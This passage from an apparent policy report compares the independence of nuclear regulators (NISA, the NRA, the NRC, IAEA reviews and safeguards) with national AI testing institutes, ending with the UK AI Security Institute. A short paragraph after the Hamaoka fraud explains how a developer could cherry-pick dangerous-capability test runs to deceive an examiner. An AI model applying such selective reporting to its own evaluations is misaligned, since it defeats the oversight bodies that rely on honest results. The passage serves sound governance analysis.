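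When regulators began to favour binding rules in 2010, the operators lobbied through their trade federation to slow them down. They feared lawsuits and having to modify reactors already in operation. NISA also failed to pass on to TEPCO measures that the United States had ordered after the 11 September 2001 attacks. NAIIC thought these measures might have prevented the accident, and TEPCO's investigators thought they might have helped to stop it from developing.

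The pressure on NISA came mainly from the companies. The summary describes no order from a METI minister to drop the blackout rule or ignore the tsunami risk. A regulator outside the ministry could have behaved the same way if it still asked operators what they wanted before writing each rule.

### The IAEA mission of 2007 judged NISA independent

The foreign regulators who described NISA were reviewing it because Japan had invited the IAEA to compare the country's regulatory system with the agency's safety standards. Ten experts from nine countries, including France, the United States and China, spent 25 to 30 June 2007 in Japan with two IAEA staff. They read NISA's self-assessment, interviewed officials, watched an inspection and visited TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant.

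The IAEA team concluded that NISA was "effectively independent from ANRE", in line with GS-R-1, the standard then in force. Its grounds were thin. The law required the minister to put safety first in a conflict, and METI had written this priority into its strategic plan. The team only suggested that Japan could state NISA's independence more clearly in its legislation.

The team judged NISA's independence only from ANRE, even though it wrote that METI also promoted nuclear energy. A minister's duty to favour safety is also not the same as protecting the regulator from the minister. GS-R-1, like the current IAEA standards, required freedom from undue pressure. To find out whether NISA had that freedom, the team would have had to examine what NISA decided when safety was expensive. The slow earthquake checks, which NISA had begun the year before, were one such case.

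The team did warn that staff rotation and a planned 5% cut in government posts could threaten effective regulation, and it found no formal system for NISA employees to raise internal concerns. But it also had the impression that NISA tended to direct and overrule operators without listening to them. Five years later, NAIIC found that the companies had in effect captured NISA. Both could be true, because NISA's inspections concentrated on technical criteria for hardware, and a regulator can be very strict about these details while giving way on the few decisions that cost a company a great deal. Outsiders who watch inspections for six days will mostly see the strictness.

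In 2007, an IAEA team asked Japan for clearer regulatory roles but was satisfied with NISA's independence. The Japan Times' *time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) was therefore only half right when it claimed after the accident that the IAEA had already given Japan the same advice on both in 2007. According to Phys.org's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016), the Japanese regulator Masakazu Shima said that the 2007 mission had also raised problems with inspections and that Japan never acted on them.

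### NISA on the eight tests

The grades below use the evidence that was available after the accident.

| Test | In law | In practice | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from promotion | Not met | Not met | Part of METI; the minister delegated its powers; its policy staff had METI careers |
| Legal powers | Partly met | Partly met | Licensing and inspection, but no rules on severe accidents; enforced fixes after major incidents but not the earthquake work |
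| Resources | Not met | Partly met | Another ministry had the final say on staff numbers; NISA largely kept its staff |
| Competence | Partly met | Not met | Training programmes, but a rotation rule; accepted an industry-influenced tsunami method unchecked |
| Freedom of decision | Partly met | Not met | Safety-first duty on the minister, who still decided; operators wrote the reasons for a safety exemption |
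| Freedom to report | Partly met | Not met | Transparency was official policy; no records or publication on tsunami defences |
| No conflicting duties | Partly met | Not shown | A safety mandate, but one of its two main laws also covered the reliability of power supply |
| No staff interests | Partly met | Not shown | A "no-return" rule that NAIIC wanted applied without exception |

Some of these grades are open to dispute. In 2007 the IAEA team praised NISA's recruitment and training for achieving "high technical competence", which could justify raising the competence grade to partly met. The grades on legal powers are generous because they credit NISA's thorough responses to major incidents, which the IAEA team also praised, even though NISA did little about a danger that had not yet caused an incident. On staff interests, the policy makers' hopes of a good post at METI count against separation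 from promotion instead, because METI was not an operator. The "partly met" in law is only an inference from NAIIC's wording, which suggests that a rule against returning to a promoting body existed but had exceptions.

In practice, NISA fails four tests and passes none, but almost nobody outside Japan could have given it these grades in 2007. The industry's part in the tsunami method, the missing records and the operators' blackout report came to light because a commission with legal powers investigated after the disaster. A foreign government working from published documents would have found a favourable IAEA judgement and a good public relations programme, and would have marked most of the practice column "not shown". Anyone who read the statutes could have given the grades in law, where NISA already failed on separation from promotion.

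### Was the ministry to blame?

Four bodies investigated the accident, and they distrusted one another from the start. Prime Minister Naoto Kan's cabinet set up an inquiry in May 2011. The opposition Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed when Japan built its reactors, feared that this inquiry would blame its past governments, so it helped persuade parliament to create NAIIC. Yoichi Funabashi, a former newspaper editor, organized a private investigation, and TEPCO investigated itself. The comparison of their reports in *Lessons From Fukushima* shows that all four found Japan had prepared badly for such an accident, and that only TEPCO called the tsunami unforeseeable. In late 2012 and early 2013, TEPCO withdrew many of its views on who was accountable.

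The investigators disagreed on why the regulators had been so weak. The cabinet's inquiry, which conducted almost 800 interviews in private, hardly discussed ties between regulators and industry. It suggested that the regulators were too small, knew too little, and lacked authority over the operators. When Kan asked during the crisis whether pumping seawater into a reactor could restart the nuclear chain reaction, neither NISA's deputy head nor the NSC's chairman gave him a proper answer. The private investigation, which conducted more than 300 interviews, added that power companies had far more money and know-how than the agencies, that the civil service trained generalists, and that nobody could tell which agency was responsible for what.

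NISA's limited expertise explains much of its failure, including its uncritical acceptance of the tsunami method. But it does not explain why NISA did nothing about a danger it had known of since 2006, because a regulator needs little expertise to ask a company in writing what it will do if water reaches its generators. NISA's limited expertise and its position inside the ministry also partly overlap as explanations, because METI's career system supplied many of NISA's generalists.

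In his preface to the parliamentary findings, Kurokawa blames Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority. He says other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same. This is hard to test, and it fits badly with the commission's own conclusion that the root causes lay in organizations and regulatory systems. The United States had a regulator with the same conflict of interest until 1974, so the conflict can arise without Japanese culture. Reformers can also do little about culture, but they can easily add a procedure for raising concerns inside an agency, and the lack of one can have the same effect as obedience.

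Others point to the poor use of new science. Researchers warned repeatedly that tsunamis could exceed what the plant was designed to withstand, and NAIIC found that the regulators had a negative attitude to new knowledge from abroad. Japan also tended to revise its nuclear laws only after accidents. All of this is well supported, but it mostly explains how the delay happened, not why anyone tolerated it. In each case, the delay saved the operators money or trouble.

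The NSC offers the best evidence on whether NISA's place in METI was the main cause of its failure. The NSC was outside METI and could demand reports from NISA, yet NAIIC found that it too "went along" with TEPCO. Its own panel had left severe accidents to the operators in 1991. If being inside METI had been the whole problem, the NSC should have behaved differently. NAIIC wrote that NISA's place in METI was "further exacerbating the problem", which suggests that it made the problem worse but was not the root cause.

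Most plausibly, the companies captured both regulators, and METI's control of NISA made this easier. The minister had no reason to welcome an expensive safety order, and NISA's staff depended on the same ministry for their careers. Moving NISA out of METI in 2006 would probably have helped, but without better staff, firmer laws and open records, NISA might still have been captured, as the NSC was. An AI institute would face the same risk if it left the ministry promoting the AI industry but still relied on developers to explain their own models.

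### The Nuclear Regulation Authority since 2012

In 2012 Japan replaced NISA and the NSC with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a commission outside METI. An IAEA (2016) review team found that the NRA had demonstrated independence and transparency, but needed stronger technical competence before more reactors restarted. According to the IAEA, a follow-up mission in 2020 found that inspections had improved. Another team visited from 26 January to 6 February 2026 and sent its findings in May, according to the NRA's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) told an IAEA meeting that this team had observed "a highly independent regulator with clear leadership".

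These judgements support the view that the NRA has resisted capture, but similar judgements cleared NISA in 2007, and the latest quotation comes from the Japanese government. The NRA has been under a good deal of pressure, and its decisions under that pressure are a better guide.

Jiji Press' *15 Years On* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi campaigned on nuclear energy as a way to lower electricity bills, and that her party agreed with its coalition partner to bring reactors back. METI still promotes nuclear power, and its draft targets would replace up to five retiring reactors by the 2040s and 11 to 14 by the 2050s, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan proposes replacement of up to 14 nuclear reactors* (2026). The NRA has nevertheless determined that the Tsuruga-2 reactor does not meet its standards, according to a headline that JAIF, an industry association, listed beside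 its article *Keidanren Publishes Its Chairman’s Vision of Japan’s Future*.

A decision on anti-terrorism facilities is harder to interpret. After Fukushima, Japan required operators to build separate facilities that could cool a reactor remotely after an attack, such as an aircraft impact, and the NRA gave them five years. Operators missed the deadline at 11 of 12 reactors. In February 2026 the NRA decided to review the deadline and to consider starting the five-year period at a later date, according to The Japan News' *NRA Looks to Review Deadline for N-Plants to Install Anti-Terrorism Facilities* (2026). The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said a regulator should not enforce rules that nobody can follow, and denied that the move was deregulation.

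As with the earthquake checks, the companies were late and the regulator considered giving them more time. But this rule was binding, and two restarted reactors would have to shut down if their owners missed the existing deadlines. The NRA also discussed the change in a regular meeting and defended it at a press conference. Critics can at least see the concession and argue against it, which was impossible with TEPCO's private deadline of 2016.

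The NRA's staffing has drawn criticism too. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), an anti-nuclear group, found that the NRA had placed employees on loan from companies it regulates and their subcontractors in its licensing departments and regional offices. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) concedes that these employees are a small share of the NRA's 1,064 staff and that a rule bars them from handling their own company's business. The NRA would probably earn "partly met" on the staff-interests test, because the rule is sensible but an employee on loan may still hesitate to offend an industry they will return to.

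The NRA needs such people because it has too few new recruits, and about half its staff are in their 50s or older. In March 2026 the government planned a joint body for training nuclear workers that would bring the NRA together with METI, power companies and reactor makers, according to The Japan News' *Government to Establish ‘Command Center’ for Developing Nuclear Power Personnel* (2026). Shared training is a reasonable response to the shortage, but it would put the regulator and the promoter on the same committee again, with a common interest in a larger nuclear industry.

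### The Hamaoka fraud

The NRA's hardest test was Chubu Electric Power's Hamaoka plant, on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company applied to restart two reactors there in 2014 and 2015. In September 2023 the NRA broadly approved the company's estimate of the strongest shaking the plant might face (The Japan News, *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data*, 2026). In February 2025 a whistleblower told the NRA that the company had supplied false data for years.

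The NRA investigated, confirmed the falsification, and suspended its review. Yamanaka called the fraud "outrageous", according to the Associated Press' *Japan’s nuclear watchdog halts plant’s reactor safety screening over falsified data* (2026). On 14 January 2026 the NRA ordered a detailed report and on-site inspections, according to Kim's *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report*. Chubu Electric had expected a restart to save it about 260 billion yen a year.

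In September a committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect earthquake assessments. Chubu Electric had told the NRA that it generated 20 sets of earthquake waves and chose the one closest to the average as representative. Employees had actually chosen the wave they wanted and then picked 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that workers had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data. The president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company withdrew its application.

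By 1 December, Japanese media were citing sources who said the NRA's secretariat had given the fraud the most serious of four ratings and that a penalty would follow within the year. The final decision was still to come when 张 (2026) relayed these reports for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*.

The NRA did well on freedom of decision. It stopped a powerful company's project while the prime minister was calling for restarts, and it is hard to imagine NISA doing the same. Its record on competence is worse. Its experts had approved the estimate without detecting the selection, and without the whistleblower the reactors might have restarted on false data.

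A developer could deceive an AI institute in the same way. It could run a dangerous-capability test many times, pick a reassuring result, and select other runs that make that result look typical. Even a fully independent examiner would then approve the model unless it could repeat the runs itself or obtain all of them.

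## How outsiders check a national regulator, from peer review to inspection

Japan's regulator learned of the Hamaoka fraud from a whistleblower. Foreign governments are even further from the evidence, since they learn most of what they know about a country's reactors from its regulator. They can question the regulator every three years in a peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and foreign experts can examine it on site if its government invites them. Neither arrangement lets outsiders inspect a country without its consent. The IAEA's safeguards system comes closest to giving them that right, but it covers nuclear material, not reactor safety.

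### The Convention's review cycle

The tenth review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety ended in Vienna on 24 April 2026. That day the parties adopted the *Summary Report* (2026), which contains figures for the whole cycle.

The national reports were due on 1 September 2025. Each state reports on the convention article by article, covering its regulator's independence under Article 8, and must also respond to criticism from earlier meetings. Of the 98 parties, 13 submitted no report, and another 11, including China, submitted late. None of the 13 runs a nuclear power plant, so the missing reports probably would have contained little about reactors.

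The parties then had until 15 December to send each other written questions. They sent 5,481, but 33 parties asked none. *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), by the French nuclear regulator ASNR, describes how much work full participation takes. An ASNR team drawn mainly from its regional divisions read foreign reports and sent questions and comments to more than 80 countries. France received more than 240 questions, which ASNR's departments and the French operators answered. Many of the countries that asked nothing probably had no staff to spare for this work.

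Governments had until 16 March 2026 to reply. They answered 5,246 questions on time and 156 late, and left 79 unanswered. Bangladesh, Lebanon and Tunisia did not respond to their questions. Bangladesh's failure to respond matters most because it is building its first nuclear power plant.

Of the 98 parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, 87 came to Vienna, and eight of those gave no presentation. In the first week the parties met in seven country groups, each mixing states with nuclear programmes of different sizes and states with none. The convention's *Country Review Report for Sweden* (2026) lists 14 members of Sweden's group, including Russia and Hungary, which each run several reactors, and Austria, El Salvador and Singapore, which run no nuclear power plants. Bahrain and Bolivia, both members, did not attend the meeting. Belgium's group also had 14 members, according to the *Country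 Review Report for Belgium* (2026), and three of them (Congo, Mali and Uruguay) did not attend. A state without reactors has no industry to protect and can ask blunt questions, but it may employ few people who can judge the answers. Parties may sit in on other groups, which partly makes up for this.

Each country presents its report to its group and takes further questions. At the French session on 17 April, ASNR's deputy director general spoke about the regulatory framework, and an executive of EDF, the state-owned company that runs France's reactors, gave the operator's view. The group credited France with one "good practice" and nine "areas of good performance". ASNR lists "the promotion of new reactors" among the nine, notably through a scheme for looking at small reactor designs before authorization. ASNR may only mean early advice on safety, but promotion is an odd thing to praise under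 a treaty that requires countries to separate nuclear regulation from promotion.

Each group then agrees on a country review report by consensus. The reviewed state belongs to the group, and the Swedish and Belgian reports each list the reviewed country among their drafters. A group therefore seems able to criticize a government only if that government agrees, or at least does not object.

### What happens to a state with a weak regulator

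Suppose a group of peers doubts whether State B's regulator can resist the energy minister, as Article 8(2) requires. The group can record a "suggestion", which is an improvement it recommends, or a "challenge", which is a difficult task or a weakness that the state has to deal with. State B should then describe its progress in its next report.

Nothing else happens automatically. The convention provides no fine or suspension, and State B can go on running its reactors and buying fuel. The next review meeting is in April 2029, so foreign regulators would probably send written follow-up questions late in 2028, and the minister could carry on as before until then.

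In 2026 the groups recorded 164 challenges, 57 suggestions, 22 good practices and 207 areas of good performance. Since 79 parties gave presentations, at least 22 probably received no suggestions. The parties also noted that the groups had used different methods and reached different results, despite checklists meant to make their praise consistent, so a regulator's assessment depends partly on which group it joins.

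The reviewers also have little evidence of their own. The parties have acknowledged that they must rely on each state to report accurately and completely, and that they do not review the safety of individual plants. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed the parties for its 2010 report *Nuclear Safety*. Half of those that responded thought the lack of performance metrics limited the convention's usefulness.

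In the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, a table of significant enforcement actions against operating power reactors lists eight notices of violation in 2022, 15 in 2023 and seven in 2024, and no civil penalties in any of those years. A shared measure would help because a foreign reader cannot tell from these figures whether American operators behave well or the NRC is lenient. Readers would have the same doubt about an AI institute that reported no failed models.

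Publicity adds only a little pressure. By the time of the meeting, 12 parties had put their reports on the IAEA's public website. The IAEA was due to post the rest 90 days after the meeting, except any that a state objected to releasing. Journalists could attend the opening session and the adoption of the summary, but not the discussions of individual countries. The summary names no country with a weak regulator, and its only point about independence is that stable funding is essential.

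Peer review has some value because it makes a government put its claims in writing, where specialists can compare them with what it wrote three years earlier. A regulator under pressure at home may also welcome a question from abroad that it can show its minister. But both benefits depend on a government that cares what its peers think, and on peers who read the reports. In 2026 the parties complained, as presidents of earlier meetings had, that too many states participate only partially.

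### Missions that a state invites

The IAEA examines regulators more closely through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), whose visit to Japan in 2007 cleared NISA. The IAEA sends a mission only if a government asks for one, and agrees the scope with that government. The standards the team applies include GSR Part 1, so it can examine the regulator's independence as well as its licensing, inspection and enforcement.

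The team makes a recommendation where the country falls short of a requirement, and a suggestion where it could make its system more effective. It also names good practices that others might copy. Host governments decide whether to publish the report, and many do. Some years later they may invite a follow-up mission to check what they have done. European Union law obliges member states to invite an international review at least every ten years, but most other governments choose their own timing.

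A mission to the United States in October 2010 looked only at the NRC's programme for operating power reactors. It produced two recommendations, 20 suggestions and 25 good practices. A follow-up team in 2014 closed one recommendation and 19 suggestions, and made one new suggestion about plants moving from operation to dismantling. The United States dealt with the three remaining items by sending the IAEA a closing letter in April 2016.

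An IAEA review mission is thorough by the standards of international review, because a team on site can ask a junior inspector what happened to a difficult finding, which written questions don't allow. But the host decides whether to invite a mission, what it covers and whether to publish the findings. The reviewers are also colleagues of the people they review. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission supports more than ten IAEA review missions in an average year, so the regulators it examines may later examine it. This gives missions good experts, but may also make those experts less willing to criticize.

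The convention's reviewers can encourage a state to invite a mission, but they cannot order one. When the parties reviewed the United States in March 2023, they recorded six challenges, including deciding the scope and timing of its next IRRS mission. The others concerned reactor oversight, new reactors, new fuels, international cooperation, and the NRC's efforts to modernize. None was about independence, which was not yet a public controversy in the United States.

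### The American regulator and the White House

When Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, it protected the NRC's independence. The five commissioners who lead the agency serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent and may remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, points out in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that only the commissioners can issue a reactor licence, so not even the president can grant one. The NRC was also long exempt from the rule that agencies must send their draft regulations to the White House budget office.

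In Section 501 of the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law to speed up new reactors, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would be efficient and not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. According to the NRC's *Mission Alignment* (2025), a report to Congress, the commissioners approved the new text in January 2025. Under it, the NRC protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of civilian nuclear technology.

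President Trump went further with two executive orders. Order 14215, of 18 February 2025, ended the exemption of all independent regulatory agencies from budget office review and directed their chairmen to consult the president's office regularly and coordinate policies and priorities with it. Order 14300, of 23 May, declared that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". It told the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of more nuclear power when licensing reactors.

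In June the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic appointee whose term ran through 2029. Stein calls the dismissal abrupt and mentions none of the three permitted grounds for it. He also writes that the NRC's representative from DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team, reportedly expected the agency to "rubberstamp" reactor designs that the Department of Energy had already approved. That department inherited the old Atomic Energy Commission's role of promoting nuclear power. If the NRC simply accepted its approvals, the 1974 split between promotion and regulation would remain in law but have little practical effect.

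Order 14300 is more troubling than the ADVANCE Act. The NRC can meet the Act's requirement not to limit nuclear energy "unnecessarily" by working faster and dropping rules that add no safety, which paragraph 2.9 of GSR Part 1 does not forbid. The order's duty to facilitate nuclear power is closer to the conflicting responsibility that the paragraph does forbid, because an official who delays a reactor for a good reason now fails at one part of the mission in order to carry out another. However, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 already referred to the contribution that nuclear technology should make to general welfare, so the NRC has never worked under a purely protective law.

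### What the United States told its peers

The NRC finished the American report for the 2026 meeting in August 2025, two months after Hanson's dismissal. Under Article 8, it described the 1974 law as a "complete separation" of regulation from promotion and explained that the president could remove commissioners only on the three grounds. It also wrote that it works without "unwarranted influence" from promotional or economic considerations. It gave a fair account of Order 14215, including the end of the exemption and the duty to coordinate with the White House, and added that it was "currently evaluating" the order. Its account of the commission's independence does not mention that the president had dismissed Hanson.

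All of this could accurately describe the law, but a foreign regulator who relied on it would have learned about the protection against dismissal without learning that Hanson had been dismissed. Peers could easily read about his dismissal in the American press, and Washington could hardly have hidden it. If a less open country left out a similar event, its reviewers might never hear of it.

What the other parties asked the United States in 2026 is not yet publicly known. The NRC is unusually open about such questions and undertook to keep publishing both its national report and its written answers (NRC, 2010), but it does so slowly. The ninth report appeared in August 2022, and the NRC's *Answers to Questions From the Peer Review By Contracting Parties* followed in February 2024. In July 2026, *The United States of America National Report*, the NRC web page that lists these volumes, included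 no answers for the tenth report. If any government asked about Hanson, the public may learn of it only long after the meeting.

### The critics and the reply

Critics argue that political pressure is already affecting the NRC's work. In April 2026 the NRC decided to phase out the security inspections it led at every operating reactor, in which mock attackers tested a plant's guards every three years. Congress had required the programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, linked the decision to increasing interference by the Trump administration. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk reforms, roles at Day 1 of RIC 2026* (2026) reported that reforms at the NRC had led some people to question its independence in oversight, licensing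 and safety. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, defended the agency at RIC 2026.

The NRC can also cite its staff guidance on the new mission. The guidance requires regulatory decisions to be "free from outside influence" and calls safety and security the starting point for every decision.

Stein replies that the NRC has never been wholly independent of the rest of government, and that Congress designed it this way. Presidents have always chosen commissioners, sometimes to loosen or tighten the rules. The White House approves the agency's budget request, and Congress has forced the NRC to abandon a policy on very low risks. Stein also recalls that in 2011 the other four commissioners complained to the White House that Gregory Jaczko, the NRC's chairman under President Obama, was intimidating staff. Obama's chief of staff told the commission to seek outside help and quietly pressed Jaczko to resign.

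In Stein's view, the important protections lie inside the agency. The NRC's staff write safety evaluations largely independently of the commissioners. A separate committee of experts reviews licence applications in public meetings, and staff who disagree with a decision can force a review of their concerns. Stein thinks outside pressure to approve an unsafe project would be dangerous, whether it came from an administration, the industry or Congress, but he objects to treating every political influence as a violation.

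Stein is right about the history, and the IAEA agrees that no regulator is entirely separate from government. But his examples do not show that the events of 2025 were ordinary. Removing a commissioner in mid-term is different from choosing a new one when a term ends, because it warns the remaining commissioners that they could lose their jobs over a disliked vote. Obama's staff used informal pressure instead of formal dismissal, and Stein himself says presidents have rarely used the power to remove. The internal protections also depend on the commissioners, who can override the staff or leave a proposal without a vote for years.

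Of the eight tests, the NRC still meets separation from promotion in law, because the Department of Energy cannot direct it. It partly meets the test of no conflicting duties, since its mission now includes facilitating nuclear power. It also partly meets the test of freedom of decision in law. The White House reviews its significant rules but does not decide individual licences, and the limit on removals helps only if American courts enforce it. The NRC's record in practice is mixed. The dismissal shows pressure and the mock-attack decision relaxed a rule, but this does not prove that the pressure caused the change. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have less protection against the same pressure because it has no fixed-term commissioners.

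A foreign government would have rated the NRC higher in 2024 than a year later. By 2024 the NRC had passed an international review, and the law had kept it separate from promoters of nuclear power for fifty years. In 2025, two presidential orders and one dismissal within about four months put the higher rating in doubt. Other governments had no vote on these actions and could not have formally reviewed them until the following spring.

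### Safeguards: inspectors check the declaration

The IAEA's safeguards work differently, because the agency draws its own conclusions and does not have to trust the national authority. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Each keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium and declares them to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the accounts with the operators' records, count and measure the material, and take samples. They also seal containers and install cameras to record what happens between visits.

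Inspectors can find that a country's declaration is probably false without assessing whether its accounting office is independent, as happened with North Korea. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites that might hold waste from the undeclared separation, and North Korea refused. In April the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council.

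The inspectors' advantage comes from access, and governments can withdraw it. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next month. Access to declared sites may also not be enough. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that they had missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq while visiting the sites it declared. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that join it give the agency more information and allow visits to more places.

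Safeguards are also weakest where an AI agreement would most need them. The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), which accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer. The leading AI developers are mostly in the United States and China, and both countries are used to a system in which inspectors check other countries fully but need permission to check American and Chinese facilities.

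Plutonium is also easier to account for than an AI model. An inspector can weigh it, and a state needs several kilograms for a bomb. A state can copy a model in minutes and keep the copy on an undeclared computer. An inspector could still learn a good deal by repeating a certifier's tests on a declared model, but finding an undeclared one would be much harder.

### When the state certifies itself

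The nuclear rules on independence cover governments that run reactors themselves. Paragraph 2.11 of GSR Part 1 requires that when a government department or agency is an authorized party, the regulator be separate from it and effectively independent of it. The NRC, for example, licenses the reactors of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company that the US government owns.

The rule has a wide gap, however. Paragraph 1.9 excludes military activities from GSR Part 1, and the convention excludes them too. Similarly, under American law, the NRC has no authority over military uses of nuclear energy or over the Department of Energy's weapons facilities, and the department regulates its own nuclear activities, with limited exceptions.

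This gap is tolerable in nuclear safety. A weapons laboratory that regulates itself badly mainly endangers its own workers and neighbours, and other governments lose little by not hearing about it. Under an agreement against AI help with weapons, rival governments would worry most about the activities in the gap.

Extending the institute's powers to military models would close that gap but leave another problem. Article 8(2) and paragraph 2.11 protect a regulator from promoters, users and operating departments. They rest on the assumption that the state as a whole wants the regulator to succeed, which may not hold for a government tempted by a forbidden weapon. Even if the institute were independent of the technology ministry and the army, the government could still change the law that governs it and enforce secrecy rules against it. Its director might face prison for telling a foreign government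 about a secret military model. The eight tests include freedom to report, but no state is likely to let one of its agencies reveal its military secrets to rivals.

The director might also not want to tell. An official with secure tenure and no shares in any company can still believe that the country needs the weapon, or that a rival is also cheating, and conflict-of-interest rules don't cover patriotic motives like these.

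The institute might get little support at home if it found that its own state had broken an arms agreement, because the finding would help a foreign rival. National bodies do often find against their own governments. Courts and auditors do so regularly, and the NRC can take enforcement action against a government-owned power company. But these findings mostly concern a country's own law, and the government's domestic opponents, journalists and parliaments have reason to support them.

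Governments have reported on themselves under the convention for decades without the system collapsing, but this is a weak guide to how they would behave under an arms agreement, because they rarely gain much by lying about reactor safety. A national interest was at stake in one case at the 2026 meeting. Russia, which has occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since 2022, claimed in its national report that the plant had passed to Russian jurisdiction. Twenty-six EU countries and Euratom, the European atomic energy community, condemned the claim in a written statement to the IAEA meeting, and eleven other states joined them.

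Ukraine also told the meeting that it could only partly fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of one of its installations. According to ASNR, opposing positions on Ukraine took up a significant share of the talks on the final summary. The parties still reached consensus on a text that refers to "one Contracting Party" that had lost an installation through armed conflict, without naming Ukraine or Russia. A footnote records that some parties disagreed about the reporting on the plant. Everyone at the meeting knew where the plant was and whose soldiers were in it, but other governments would not know if a certifier's declaration about a secret AI model were false.

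## The UK AI Security Institute against the eight tests

Britain opened the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. It was the first state body set up to test advanced AI models, and several governments have since modelled their own on it. It is also the best funded. If any testing institute could become a credible certifier, it is probably this one, so the others are likely to struggle with any test it fails.

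### A unit of the Cabinet Office

The AI Security Institute is not a separate legal body. In October 2026 it still called itself, on its home page, a directorate (a unit inside a ministry) of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham had abolished that department soon after he became prime minister in July 2026 and divided its work among other departments.

Some of that work went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which helps innovative firms start and grow. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute moved instead to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The two departments are easy to confuse because the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works in both. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026),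 a letter from MPs to Narayan, gives both departments as his address.

The Cabinet Office also promotes AI. In the same reorganization it took over responsibility for the government's AI strategy and for getting the civil service to use AI. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is meant to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth, and the Cabinet Office presented the institute's transfer as part of delivering this "step change". It shares control of the Sovereign AI Fund with the business department, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The fund has £500 million to invest in British firms such as Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company founded by Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind.

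The Cabinet Office both promotes AI and houses the institute that tests it, much as Japan's METI promoted nuclear power and housed its regulator, NISA. It is also responsible for the government's own use of AI, and Article 8(2) treats the use of nuclear energy like its promotion. METI's minister signed reactor licences, so an official who wanted a reactor built had a reason to press the regulator. Britain's arrangement is better in this respect, because no developer needs a licence from the institute and a minister has had little to gain by pressing it. Ministers would have more to gain if the institute issued certificates of national compliance.

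No statute set the institute up, so none protects the people who run it. In 2023 the government announced that Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chaired the institute's predecessor, would continue as chair. In May 2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and by November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They presumably have the ordinary protections of civil servants, so a minister could not easily sack them over a finding. But no law gives them a fixed term, as American nuclear commissioners have, and the department could probably move a director to other work without giving outsiders a reason.

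According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, an earlier government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, but the aim was to strengthen voluntary cooperation with developers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied in writing that the government wanted existing regulators to deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). By November 2026 Britain still had no law on the safety of the most advanced models.

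### How a minister changed its name and remit

The UK government launched the institute with a wide range of risks to study, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name and remit in a speech to the Munich Security Conference. He said the institute was not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias, and that its scientists would concentrate on the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

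The narrower remit is an improvement for a body that might certify compliance with a ban on AI help with weapons. The way Kyle made the change is a problem, because he dropped a subject in a speech and a minister could later drop another the same way. Suppose Britain's intelligence agencies began to use a model that was very good at hacking, and treaty partners asked about it. A minister could redefine the institute's cyber work as research into criminals and terrorists, and the institute would then make no finding about the agencies' model that anyone would need to suppress.

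The AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) described the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of advanced AI in defence.

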